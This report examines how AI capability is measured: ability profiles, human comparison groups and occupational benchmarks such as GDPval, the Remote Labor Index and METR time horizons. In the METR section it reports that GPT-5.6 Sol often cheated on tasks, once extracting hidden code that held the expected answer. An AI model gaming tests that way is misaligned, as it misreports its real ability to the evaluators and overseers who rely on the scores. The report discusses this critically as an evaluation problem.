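4. They fit an S-shaped curve to the results. The model's ability is roughly the level at which it has a 50% chance of success.

Meta's Llama-3.1-405B, for example, answered 62% of the selected natural-science questions correctly, and its ability score was 4.3. If the test had contained many more level-5 questions, the 62% could have fallen below 40%, but the ability score would have stayed at 4.3. Adding stronger models to the study would not change the ability score either. The ADeLe Team, which developed the method, contrasts this with Epoch AI's index, whose values depend on the other models and benchmarks in the data.

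### One question, worked through

One question is about a 58-year-old man and requires medical knowledge. The table shows four of the question's demands and the abilities of an invented model. The model's natural sciences ability, 4.3, is taken from Llama.

| Scale | Question's demand | Model's ability | Chance of success on this scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applied sciences, including medicine | 5 | 4.0 | 27% |
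| Natural sciences | 4 | 4.3 | 57% |
| Logical reasoning | 3 | 4.0 | 73% |
| Verbal comprehension | 3 | 4.5 | 82% |

The last column comes from the simplest of Zhou and colleagues' formulas, which applies an S-shaped curve to the difference between ability and demand. According to the profile, the model understands the question well enough but may not know enough medicine, so it is likely to fail. An average benchmark score would not show the likely failure or the reason for it.

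The formula combines the chances for all 18 scales and the chance of guessing correctly into one prediction. Zhou and colleagues tried several kinds of average, and the one that best separated successes from failures lay between the arithmetic and geometric means. This suggests that strength in one ability partly makes up for weakness in another, at least for questions like these.

### How accurate are the predictions?

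Zhou and colleagues scored their predictions with a measure called AUROC. It is the probability that the predictor gave a higher chance of success to a randomly chosen question the model got right than to one it got wrong. A value of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than tossing a coin. They tested the predictor on new questions from familiar tasks, on tasks left out of its training, and on whole benchmarks left out of its training.

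| Information used for the prediction | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 18 demands and unguessability | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Question text, read by a specially trained language model | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Only atypicality, volume and unguessability | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| The model's average score | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The advantage of the demand ratings grows as the questions become less familiar. On new benchmarks, the predicted chances of success based on the ratings differed from the actual success rates by about 4 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the language model that read the questions.

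Microsoft's *ADeLe* reports about 88% accuracy on new tasks for models such as GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B. This figure appears to be an AUROC rather than the percentage of correct predictions. In the 2025 paper, GPT-4o's AUROC was 0.88 on familiar tasks, 0.85 on new tasks and 0.83 on new benchmarks. Predictions for the reasoning model o1 fell further, from 0.85 to 0.71. Zhou and colleagues think this is partly because they had too few very hard questions, since o1 answered 84% of all the questions correctly. Models from late 2026 would probably answer even more correctly, so the scales need higher levels and harder questions to remain useful.

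The results do not establish that 18 separate abilities exist. Six of the measures reached 0.74 on new benchmarks, almost the same as all of them together. Three measures that have little to do with any particular ability (how unusual, long and guessable a question is) reached 0.64 alone.

The best predictions also come from a method that doesn't use the ability profile. The predictor in the table's first row learns from each model's past successes and failures how a question's demands affect the model's chances of success. The simple formula, which does use the profile, reached an AUROC of 0.76, but Zhou and colleagues report no separate test of it on new tasks or benchmarks. Their strongest evidence therefore supports rating what questions demand, and supports the ability scores only indirectly.

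Another possible weakness is that GPT-4o rated the questions and was also one of the 15 models tested. It was the most predictable model on familiar tasks. But it was also the most predictable with the predictor that used only the question text, so its ratings cannot fully explain the result.

### What the ratings reveal about benchmarks

The demand ratings can also reveal benchmarks with poor construct validity. The ADeLe Team compared the abilities that 14 benchmarks were meant to measure, according to their designers, with the abilities their questions demanded. Each benchmark's score seems to be the number of abilities it was meant to measure and did, as a percentage of all the abilities it was meant to measure or did measure. SciBench, a set of university science problems, scored highest, at 40%, and nine of the 14 scored 0%.

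A civil service exam meant to test logical reasoning scored 0%, even though its questions certainly require logic. Zhou and colleagues also expect a benchmark's questions to need widely different levels of the ability it is supposed to test, without varying widely in the other abilities they need. If all the questions need about the same amount of logic but very different amounts of knowledge, the scores will mainly separate models by knowledge.

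The ratings may also explain why researchers disagree about whether AI models can reason. Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* (2026), which announced ADeLe's publication in the journal *Nature*, attributes the conflicting results to tests that require very different levels of the same abilities. According to Microsoft, the same model can score above 90% on an undemanding reasoning test and below 15% on a harder one, so the question becomes how demanding a test must be before the model starts to fail.

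### Matching models to work

Prunty and colleagues applied the same idea to jobs in August 2026. They had GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Flash rate how much of each of 18 capabilities a question required. They dropped two because the raters disagreed too much, and merged the other 16 into eight dimensions because the same questions tended to require several of them. They then used about 19,500 questions to estimate profiles for six systems from Google and OpenAI.

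| Dimension | Average estimate for the six systems | Correct answers on questions that require it |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic memory (knowledge of facts) | 5.6 | 59% |
| Social cognition | 4.1 | 65% |
| Language | 4.0 | 59% |
| Information integration and control | 3.7 | 59% |
| Episodic memory (memory for events) | 3.2 | 56% |
| Action planning and simulation | 2.0 | 57% |
| Instrumental reasoning (how actions and objects produce results) | 1.2 | 57% |
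| Object permanence (keeping track of things out of sight) | 0.3 | 46% |

The systems were strongest in factual knowledge, social cognition and language, and weakest in planning, instrumental reasoning and object permanence. The strongest system, Gemini 3.1 Pro, stood out mainly in planning and control.

The exact differences between the ability estimates for different dimensions are not very reliable. The systems correctly answered 59% of the questions that require factual knowledge and 57% of those that require planning, yet their estimated abilities are 5.6 for factual knowledge and 2.0 for planning. Nearly every question requires both, so the estimates depend heavily on assumptions about how abilities combine. Prunty and colleagues also do not assume that level 4 on one scale is as demanding as level 4 on another. The questions are mostly text that a model can reread, so a good score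 for episodic memory does not show that it would remember a conversation from yesterday.

The researchers surveyed 410 employees to find out what jobs require. Each chose the five most important activities in their work, picked five capabilities for each activity, and divided 100 points among them. The suitability score is an average of a system's estimated capabilities, weighted by these points.

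Prunty and colleagues tested the method on 20 simulated systems whose abilities they had set. The method's estimates closely matched the true values, with correlations of 0.92 for the systems' patterns of strengths and weaknesses and 0.91 for their suitability rankings. However, the simulation used the same assumptions as the analysis, so it shows that the calculation works if those assumptions are right. The study does not compare the suitability scores with how well the systems did any of the work. Prunty and colleagues therefore recommend using the scores to choose what to try first, and say that they are not probabilities of success.

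### Is a profile better than one score?

The profiles added little when choosing between these six systems. Gemini 3.1 Pro came first in all 18 work activities and Gemini 3 Flash came second, so one overall score would have led to almost the same choice. The employees gave planning, knowledge and language similar weights across activities. But GPT-4o mini's social and language skills moved it up to third place for building rapport.

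The profiles were more useful for choosing between activities. At one company, where 35 employees completed the survey, communicating and researching looked like the best opportunities for AI. Problem solving was just as central to the work but suited the systems less well. A single score for each system could not have shown that difference, although nobody has yet checked whether it is real.

An overall score also predicts a model's average on other benchmarks fairly well, because models that do well on one tend to do well on the rest. But an average doesn't show which questions a model will get wrong. ADeLe's ratings can predict this with moderate success, even on unfamiliar benchmarks.

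That comparison puts single scores at a slight disadvantage, because a model's average assigns the same chance of success to every question and so always gets an AUROC of 0.5. A stronger baseline would combine one overall ability score for each model with one overall difficulty rating for each new question. Zhou and colleagues did not include such a baseline, so it is unclear how much of ADeLe's success comes from measuring separate abilities and how much from recognising hard questions.

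## Which humans should a machine be compared with?

A model's ADeLe ability score doesn't depend on who else takes the test, but whether that score is "human-level" depends on which humans it is compared with, and changing the comparison group can reverse the answer. Fewer than one person in a thousand speaks Finnish, so a machine that translates it badly still outperforms more than 99.9% of humanity, though it might rank last among professional Finnish translators.

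Researchers have compared machines with a typical adult, a well-educated adult, adults who already have the relevant skill, the best specialist in each field, and all the specialists working together.

### DeepMind's Levels of AGI

Google DeepMind's Levels of AGI framework compares AI systems with adults who already have the relevant skill. In *Position*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) arrange these systems in a grid, with rows for performance (how well a system does a task compared with people) and columns for generality (the range of tasks it can do that well).

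| Level | Performance | Narrow example | General example in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | – | Calculator software | Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do the tasks |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | SHRDLU, a rule-based program from 1971 | ChatGPT |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, a grammar checker | None |
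| 4: Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue | None |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | None |

To be Competent at writing English, for example, a system must do at least as well as the median adult who is literate and fluent in English. Comparing systems only with skilled adults makes the standard much stricter for rare skills than for common ones. If 2% of adults can write software, a system at the median of that group outperforms 99% of all adults. Almost everyone can recognise a friend's face, so the median of skilled adults there is close to the median of all adults.

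Morris and colleagues do not define how good someone must be to count as skilled. If anyone who has written a ten-line program counts as a skilled programmer, a system will reach the 90th percentile much sooner than if only professionals do. Researchers can also easily change the comparison group without noticing. Morris and colleagues rated the image generator DALL-E 2 as Expert because its pictures were better than most people could draw, which compares it with the general public instead of with people who can draw.

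To reach a level of AGI, a system must meet the threshold on "most" cognitive tasks. The researchers don't propose a list of tasks or an exact percentage. They expect the share to be very high but below 100%, because people have gaps too. As with ARC-AGI-3, failing is more conclusive than passing. To confirm a level, testers would have to keep adding new tasks until the remaining failures were too unusual to matter.

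Other definitions of AGI fall at different levels of the grid. The researchers place the definition in OpenAI's charter closest to Exceptional AGI. Shane Legg's idea of a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people typically can is closest to Competent AGI. Blaise Agüera y Arcas's view that early large language models were already AGI corresponds to Emerging AGI.

A September 2025 revision of the 2023 framework renamed Level 4, previously "Virtuoso", but kept its threshold. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) proposed five levels of generality in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) links this proposal to their objection that the original grid has only two categories, narrow and general. A chatbot that can write and translate but cannot see or plan does not clearly fit either category.

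Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026) made a more important change in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*. They treat a system's level as the "floor" of its capability profile, and its strengths as spikes above that floor. Under the 2023 rule, the forgetful mathematician might have counted as Competent if memory made up only a small share of the tasks. Under the new rule, its poor memory keeps it at the bottom of the scale, however good its mathematics.

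### The best specialist, or all of them together

Level 5 requires a system to outperform everyone at a task. AlphaFold does this for one task. A general system at this level would have to beat the best chemist at chemistry, the best lawyer at law and so on. No single person could do that, because even the best chemist is an amateur at most other things.

Hendrycks and colleagues test abilities that well-educated individuals often have, and reject a "superhuman aggregate" of everything such people know between them as a standard for AGI. They call their target human-level AI, in contrast to "economy-level" AI, which would also need specialised know-how.

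*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) does use all the specialists together, but as a standard for superintelligence. Its example is a system that reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, and does so in perhaps a tenth of the time. The experts have only the technology of 2010, because otherwise they could in theory build a superintelligence and let it solve the problem. Fixing the date also keeps the standard from rising as better tools and textbooks make people more capable.

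Genewein and colleagues require AGI to perform roughly as well as the median person on most cognitive tasks. They equate this with Competent AGI, although that level refers to the median *skilled* adult. The difference is large in areas such as software, law and Finnish, where the median person has no skill.

| Comparison group | Standard for | The comparison for writing software |
|---|---|---|
| Typical adult | AGI, in Genewein and colleagues | Someone who probably cannot program |
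| Well-educated adult | AGI, in Hendrycks and colleagues | A graduate, who may not be able to program either |
| Skilled adults in each task | Levels 2 to 4 of the DeepMind framework | A middle-ranking programmer, or one in the top 10% or 1% |
| Best specialist in each field | Level 5 of the DeepMind framework | The best programmer alive |
| All specialists together | Superintelligence, in Genewein and colleagues | Tens of thousands of programmers working together for ten years |

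### The all-round person

Burnell and colleagues use the same sample of educated adults as the comparison group for all ten of their faculties. Half the sample scores above the median in any one faculty, but few people do so in all ten. If the ten abilities were independent, the share would be (1/2)^10, or one person in 1,024.

People who are strong in one ability tend to be strong in others, and Ilić and Gignac report an average correlation between abilities of close to 0.5. If ten abilities were jointly normal (the many-dimensional version of the bell curve) and every pair correlated at 0.5, one person in 11 would be above the median in all ten.

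The figure of one in 11 can be derived by imagining that each person draws eleven random numbers from the same bell curve, centred on zero. Each of the ten abilities gets its own number, and all ten share the eleventh. An ability score is the ability's own number plus the shared one, which makes every pair of scores correlate at 0.5. All ten scores are above zero exactly when the shared number, with its sign reversed, is lower than each of the other ten. The reversed number follows the same bell curve as the others, so it is equally likely to have any rank among the eleven, and it is the lowest one time in 11.

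A machine slightly above the median in every faculty would therefore have an all-round ability that about ten people in eleven lack. But at the 55th percentile, for example, it would still lose to 45% of people in any one faculty, and probably to almost every specialist in the specialist's own field. People can manage without all-round ability because they divide up the work, so a hospital does not need its surgeons to be good accountants.

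Reaching the 99th percentile in all ten faculties is much harder. With the same correlations of 0.5, only about one person in 100,000 would do it, so a sample of 1,000 people would probably include none.

Morris and colleagues point out in their 2026 paper that people's abilities are uneven too, so they use group averages as the baseline. They express a model's score as a number of standard deviations above or below the human average. The standard deviation measures how widely people's scores are spread.

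| Test | Human average | Standard deviation | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Distance from human average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025, a school mathematics competition | 6.24 | 3.5 | 13.20 | +1.99 |
| ARC-AGI-1, visual puzzles | 64.2% | 22.8% | 41% | −1.02 |

The two rows compare the model with different kinds of people. The mathematics average comes from competitors, whom the researchers treat as experts, while the puzzle average represents people in general. Most adults would do far worse than the competitors, so if the model were compared with typical adults, its lead in mathematics would be larger and its profile would look more jagged, even though the model had not changed.

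### People and models on one scale

Instead of choosing one group, researchers can put several on the same scale as the models. General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone* adds groups of people to the scale behind Epoch AI's index, treating each group as if it were another model. On mainly technical and scientific benchmarks, these were the estimates:

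| Group or model | Estimated capability |
|---|---|
| Average human | 0.55 |
| Skilled generalist, with advanced education in another field | 1.54 |
| Expert in the field | 2.54 |
| GPT-5 | 2.81 |
| Committee of experts | 2.97 |
| Top performer | 4.53 |

The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab got this sensible order of human groups only after removing eight of the 38 benchmarks, including ARC-AGI and several tests of common sense. With all 38, average people ranked above the experts.

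Part of the reason was missing data. Researchers had tested average people mostly on tasks that are easy for people but were hard for AI, so average people scored high on a scale based on what models find difficult. They had tested skilled people mostly on hard science questions. On one set of these, GPQA Diamond, highly educated people from other fields got 22% right, less than the 25% expected from guessing. When the lab filled some gaps with assumed scores, most of the expert groups again scored above average people.

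More data would not solve the whole problem, because on a single scale, whoever has the higher value should do better on every benchmark. An average person may do better than a model at visual puzzles but worse at chemistry, and no pair of values on that scale can account for both results.

### Four axes and nine groups of people

In September 2026 the lab published a version with four axes. It is a form of item response theory (IRT) in which each test-taker has four abilities instead of one:

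expected score = g + (1 − g) / (1 + e^(−(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + a₃θ₃ + a₄θ₄ − D)))

- θ₁ to θ₄ (theta) are the test-taker's abilities on the four axes.
- a₁ to a₄ are the benchmark's weights, which determine how much each ability helps.
- D is the benchmark's difficulty.
- g is the score expected from guessing, such as 25% on a test with four options.

If the weighted abilities add up to exactly D, the expected score is halfway between guessing and full marks, which is 62.5% on a four-option test. An average person can now have a high value for puzzles and a low one for science. The scoring is still compensatory, meaning that strength in one ability can make up for weakness in another. The lab also tried a version in which a benchmark required all its abilities at once, but the calculation did not converge.

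The lab included nine human groups: average people, skilled generalists, experts, a committee of each of these three, top performers, and two groups of high-school students. It named each axis after the benchmarks that depend on it most.

| Axis | Typical benchmarks | Best AI models in August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid Intelligence | ARC-AGI and other visual puzzles | Probably above average people, near skilled generalists and below experts |
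| Scientific Knowledge and Reasoning | Graduate-level science, advanced mathematics | Above all nine groups |
| Agentic Capabilities | Long tasks, such as changing software | About level with skilled generalists |
| Legacy QA | Older question-answering tests | Below people, but nobody had run the main tests on recent models |

On one chemistry benchmark, experts scored 43% and the best model 81%. The lab thinks results like this reflect models' broad recall of facts more than their ability to do science. The questions cover the whole field, and a chemist may know only part of it well.

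Every model on the science axis since 2023 ranks above all the human groups, whereas on the lab's single scale, AI overtook experts only in May 2025. The two versions use different sets of benchmarks, but such a large shift suggests that exactly where people rank depends heavily on the method.

The result for fluid intelligence is probably out of date. The lab finished its analysis before the release of GPT-6 Astra, which generally needed fewer actions than the human baseline on ARC-AGI-3. The lab had projected from trends up to August that AI would reach expert level on this axis in spring 2027 and pass top performers by mid-2028.

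### How reliable are the placements?

Only 6% of the cells in the lab's table of test-takers and benchmarks contain a score, and the average test-taker has about six scores. With so little data, repeated runs of the calculation produced two different sets of axes, so the lab had to add assumptions to get a single set. It required experts to be at least as good as skilled generalists on every axis, and a committee to be at least as good as one of its members. It also assumed that each new model would probably improve on its predecessor, though the data could outweigh this assumption.

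Years of specialising in chemistry might leave someone worse at visual puzzles than other educated people. That possibility matters when choosing a comparison group, but the index could not show it because the lab's rule about experts excludes it in advance.

Even with these assumptions, four of the ten runs produced a different answer, in which AI models were close to overtaking every human group on agentic tasks but were still below the average person in fluid intelligence. The lab bases its main results on the other six runs, but that majority is weak evidence because both answers fit the scores equally well.

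Some of the human scores come from very few people. On one visual test, the score for average humans comes from three volunteers. On a hard mathematics benchmark, the score for skilled generalists comes from one computer science student "who does not especially like mathematics", and the score for experts comes from a student who had won three gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The groups are also loosely defined, since the lab's earlier version classified the same medallist as a top performer.

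The case for using more than one axis is much stronger than the case for any particular placement. Four axes predicted the scores that the lab had left out of the calculation far better than one axis did.

*Tracking AI progress across 18 cognitive dimensions*, also from the lab, instead starts with ADeLe's scales and adds a human reference afterwards. The reference is an imaginary student aged 13 or 14, who correctly answers every question that at least 20% of students got right in an international school test, and no others. Language models overtook this student between mid-2023 and mid-2024 on every group of abilities the lab could compare.

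A real student in the top 20% might do worse than the imaginary one, because the 20% of students who solve one question are not always the same 20% who solve the next. The lab also looked at another team's attempt to extend the scales to the world's whole population, but judged that step "too fragile for now".

### Are people general at all?

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), including the neural network pioneer Yann LeCun, reject humans as the model of general intelligence. Their paper, *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, argues that evolution made humans good at what survival required, such as moving, seeing and planning, and that people mistake this range for generality because they cannot see their own blind spots.

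The main example Goldfeder and colleagues give is Magnus Carlsen, whom many regard as the greatest chess player of all time. He is far better than other people, but programs that are not especially hard to write can beat him. From this, they conclude that humans in general are bad at chess and that Carlsen seems good only by human standards. They add that some animals can navigate by echoes, which people cannot do well.

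They also argue that generality is inefficient. A system with limited energy and computing power should do better if it concentrates on a few tasks, so they would not expect the best AI for folding proteins to be the best at folding laundry. They support this with the "no free lunch" theorem, which states that no learning method is best for every problem. The theorem gives their argument only limited support, because it weights all possible problems equally, including ones with no pattern to learn. One system could still do well across the much smaller range of problems that people care about.

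They propose "superhuman adaptable intelligence" in place of AGI. A system with this intelligence could learn to outperform humans at any task humans can do, and to do useful tasks that humans cannot. Testers would measure how quickly it acquires new skills. This is close to Chollet's definition of intelligence, but Chollet wants to measure progress against human intelligence and they do not.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk object that the argument confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. They say the brain is general because it could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that real people have limited time, memory and attention, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems.

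That reply is fair, but it does not make human breadth a poor reference. Carlsen's losses to computers show that machines can far exceed human performance at chess, but they show little about breadth. Carlsen can presumably also follow a recipe, comfort a friend and learn a new game from its rules, while a chess program can do none of these. Burnell and colleagues use human abilities as a reference for breadth because a system with a serious gap in those abilities is likely to fail at some real tasks.

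The new definition also requires testers to choose which humans to compare a system with. To test whether a system can learn to outperform humans at chess, a tester must decide whether it has to beat a typical adult, a club player or Magnus Carlsen. Measuring how fast a system learns involves the same choice. ARC Prize needed hundreds of human players to decide what counted as efficient on ARC-AGI-3.

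Goldfeder and colleagues accept that human performance "can be a useful reference point during early development". How long it stays useful depends on the ability. Comparing chess programs with people stopped being informative long ago, because the best programs beat everyone. In long-term memory, where GPT-5 scored zero, even a typical adult was a demanding standard.

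## How do AI systems compare with specialists at their own work?

If an AI system is meant to do people's jobs, it makes sense to compare it with specialists such as lawyers, nurses and editors in their own fields. Evaluation by occupation samples work from many professions and compares the AI's output with a professional's. It resembles Nils Nilsson's employment test, but covers parts of jobs rather than whole jobs.

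### Tasks from 44 occupations

OpenAI built the benchmark GDPval, whose name refers to gross domestic product (GDP), to measure this kind of work. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, describe how they chose the tasks:

1. They took the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP, including manufacturing, finance and health care.
2. GPT-4o sorted each occupation's tasks, as listed in a US government database, into digital and non-digital ones. An occupation qualified if at least 60% of its tasks were digital, with important and frequent tasks counting for more.
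3. Within each sector, they kept the qualifying occupations with the highest total wages. This left 44 occupations, whose workers together earn $3 trillion a year.
4. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 30 tasks for each occupation, based on their own work.

OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025) lists the occupations, which include lawyers, software developers, registered nurses, concierges and private detectives. In one task, an account manager at a medical equipment company has to use a price list to prepare a quote for a client. The average task takes a professional about seven hours, though half take four hours or less.

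Experts from the same occupation then receive the request and rank two or more unlabelled pieces of work. Each comparison takes them more than an hour. The published results cover 220 of the 1,320 tasks, five for each occupation. The experts could sometimes guess which work came from an AI, because Grok, for example, occasionally mentioned its own name. They agreed with one another 71% of the time.

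### Wins, ties and losses

In the first results, from September 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 did best. Experts rated its work as better than the professional's, or equally good, in 47.6% of comparisons. By February 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74%, made up of 60% wins and 14% ties, according to Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*

This measure counts a tie as a success for the AI, so an AI as good as the professionals would score above 50%. For example, if 14% of comparisons between two equally good professionals ended in ties, each would win 43% and have a win-or-tie rate of 57%. GPT-5.2 Pro scored well above 57%, and Claude Opus 4.1 scored below it.

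The win-or-tie rate counts every loss equally, whether the AI's work was slightly weaker than the professional's or dangerously wrong. When other experts reviewed the tasks that GPT-5 had lost, they most often rated its work as usable but weaker. About 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic". About 3% were catastrophic, for errors such as a wrong diagnosis or an insult to a customer.

GPT-5 finished tasks about 90 times as fast as the experts, but someone also has to find its mistakes. Patwardhan and colleagues calculated how long a task would take if an expert checked the model's work and redid anything unsatisfactory. Checking takes 109 minutes on average, and doing the task from scratch takes 404. If the model succeeds 39% of the time, the expected total is 4 minutes for the model, 109 for checking and 61% of 404 for redoing, or about 360 minutes. The expert therefore works only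 1.12 times as fast as without the model. With GPT-4o, which succeeded 12.5% of the time, the same procedure would have slowed the expert down.

More recent results are harder to compare with human performance. On version 2 of GDPval-AA, its own version of the benchmark, Artificial Analysis (2026) gives Claude Fable 5.1 an Elo rating of 1,853, 130 points above Fable 5. On the usual Elo scale, judges would prefer the newer model's work about two times out of three. But the version that Brand and Burnham examined compared models only with one another, and such a rating doesn't measure whether the work is as good as a professional's. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's September 2026 announcement of that model, gives no GDPval score.

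### Would a client accept it?

The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI, tests AI systems on whole freelance projects. In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) describe buying samples of past work, mainly from freelancers on the platform Upwork, and assembling 240 projects. Each includes the brief, any files the freelancer needed, and the finished work. One freelancer spent 60 hours on a 3D model of a pair of earbuds and five animations of their features. The average project took 29 hours and cost $633.

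Three evaluators compare the AI's work with the freelancer's and decide by majority whether the AI's is at least as good and whether a reasonable client would accept it. The percentage of projects that pass is the automation rate. In October 2025 the best system, an AI agent called Manus, scored 2.5%. About 18% of the AI systems' submissions had corrupted or unusable files, and 36% were incomplete, such as a video that lasted eight seconds instead of eight minutes.

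The best rate has since risen to 15.8%, or about 38 of the 240 projects. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports this result for Claude Fable 5, ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 at 8.3% and GPT-5.5 at 6.3%. Some of the improvement may come from the harness. Early systems had an hour for each project, while the newer ones had up to 24 hours and a second AI agent that criticised drafts until it approved them or the budget ran out.

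The Center for AI Safety also tried replacing the human evaluators with an AI judge. The judge ranked the models in roughly the right order but gave GPT-5.5 a rate of 17.9%, almost three times the human figure. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to produce an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom, but its actual 3D model was crude and had no textures. A judge that looked only at the picture would overrate the project.

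### Work that a program can check

*Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026) avoids most of this judging by using work that a program can check. Professionals in 55 fields supplied projects that had taken them days or weeks, along with the finished results, which are hidden from the AI. In a manufacturing task, for instance, the program first checks whether the cutting tool would collide with anything. If it would, the score is zero. Otherwise, the score depends on how accurately the AI's instructions would shape the part.

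This method limits the kind of work the benchmark can include. Sun and colleagues would accept a request to rebuild an existing game, because a program can compare the copy with the original, but they would reject a request to design a game with monsters, because no program could check whether the game was any good. The benchmark therefore tests whether an AI can produce a specified result more than whether it can decide what is worth producing.

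In the first results from *Agents' Last Exam*, GPT-5.5 with OpenAI's Codex software passed 24% of the public tasks but none of the 38 hardest. Snorkel AI's leaderboard for version 1.1 covers 122 public tasks. Gemini 4 Carbon is now first with 45.9%, followed by Kimi 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 5.5 with 43.4% each and GPT-6 Astra with 42.6%. With partial credit, Gemini 4 Carbon scores 77.4%. OpenAI reports 59.3% for Astra but does not specify the benchmark version or scoring method, so that figure can't be compared with the leaderboard scores.

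| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index | Agents' Last Exam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | Tasks from 44 occupations | 240 freelance projects | Past projects from 55 fields |
| Time a professional needs | 7 hours on average | 29 hours on average | Hours to weeks |
| Judge | Experts in the same occupation | Evaluators acting as a client | Mostly a program |
| Success | Better than the professional's work, or equal to it | At least as good, and acceptable to a client | Full marks on the checks |
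| Best first result | 47.6% | 2.5% | 24% |
| Best later result | 74%, GPT-5.2 Pro | 15.8%, Claude Fable 5 | 45.9%, Gemini 4 Carbon |

The pass rate in Agents' Last Exam is also less useful for comparing AI systems with specialists than the other two measures, because there is no pass rate for people. A second expert given the same instructions might fail some of the checks too, so the 45.9% pass rate could be better or worse than a typical specialist's.

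### Why the scores differ so much

In February 2026 the best score was 74% on GDPval and about 4% on the Remote Labor Index. An obvious explanation is that the Remote Labor Index has longer tasks, and GDPval's results offer some support for this. Models did best on GDPval tasks that take people less than two hours, and their win rates fell steadily as the tasks got longer.

But length cannot be the whole explanation, because success on the Remote Labor Index does not fall as projects get longer. The Center for AI Safety points out that AI models still cannot transcribe a piece of music, which a skilled musician can do quickly, yet they can finish in minutes some digital art or code that would take a person hours. The type of work probably matters more. GDPval consists mostly of research and writing, while the Remote Labor Index leans towards video, design and 3D models, partly because evaluators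 must be able to inspect the results in a web browser.

Missing context can also lower a score. GDPval's instructions are precise and come with all the necessary files. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the instructions to 42% of their length, for example by leaving out where to find particular data, GPT-5 did worse. The Remote Labor Index provides equally full context, so missing context does little to explain the gap between the two benchmarks. But employees routinely have to work out such details for themselves, which is a reason to expect models to do worse in an office than on either benchmark. Models with internet access may also have an advantage on the roughly 5% of GDPval tasks that are set at a time that has now passed, such as one that requests a forecast of the energy market for early 2025.

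GDPval and the Remote Labor Index also give their judges different tasks. GDPval's experts choose which piece of work they prefer, and Brand and Burnham question whether they judge it as a paying customer would or are influenced by how it looks. Claude Opus 4.1 owed part of its lead to good formatting and slide layout. The Remote Labor Index's evaluators decide whether a client would accept the work, and they spend only about 11 minutes on each decision. They agreed 94% of the time in the first round, but evaluators can easily agree when almost all the work fails. Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to drop as the AI's work becomes more complex.

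### How long a task can a model finish?

METR's time horizon measures a model by the length of the tasks it can complete, counted in human working time. METR usually quotes the 50% horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. In June 2026, METR (2026) put the 50% horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks at about 11.3 hours.

Few employers would accept a worker who fails half of their tasks. Requiring 80% success instead of 50% shortens the time horizon by an amount that depends on how quickly a model becomes more reliable as tasks get shorter. METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol gives no 80% figure, so the table starts from its 50% horizon of 11.3 hours and uses two invented assumptions about the odds of success. A 50% success rate corresponds to odds of 1 to 1, and an 80% rate to odds of 4 to 1.

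| Required success | Odds | Horizon if halving the task doubles the odds | Horizon if halving the task raises the odds by half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 11.3 hours | 11.3 hours |
| 80% | 4 to 1 | 2.8 hours | 1.1 hours |
| 95% | 19 to 1 | 36 minutes | 4 minutes |

Under the first assumption, the task has to be halved twice, to 2.8 hours, to raise the odds of success from 1 to 4. Two models with the same 50% horizon could therefore be very different to work with.

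Even the 11.3-hour estimate is doubtful, because GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated. In one task, it extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer. METR normally counts such attempts as failures, which gives 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. Counting them as successes gives more than 270 hours, and leaving them out gives 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. METR considers none of these figures a robust measurement.

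The horizon also applies only to the kind of work METR tests. The Center for AI Safety tried to calculate one for the Remote Labor Index, but the method assumes that tasks which take people longer are harder for AI, and this was not true of the projects in that index. A model with an 11-hour horizon in software may be unable to do a one-hour job in music.

### A doctor without colleagues

A comparison with professionals also depends on which professionals take part and what help they have. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) describes a study published in *Science* that October. The company's AI system MAI-DxO and generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the AI was right 83% of the time, while the physicians, who could consult reference materials, were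 right 36% of the time. On more typical emergency cases, the AI's lead was smaller, 80% to 47%.

The AI did much better in these results than a generalist working alone, but in practice a generalist who couldn't diagnose a patient would often consult a specialist. A blood specialist would probably do better than a generalist on a rare blood disease. But giving every case to the right specialist would make the test too easy, because the choice of specialist would reveal which part of the body to suspect. A fairer test would let the generalist decide whom to consult, and would count the time and cost of each consultation.

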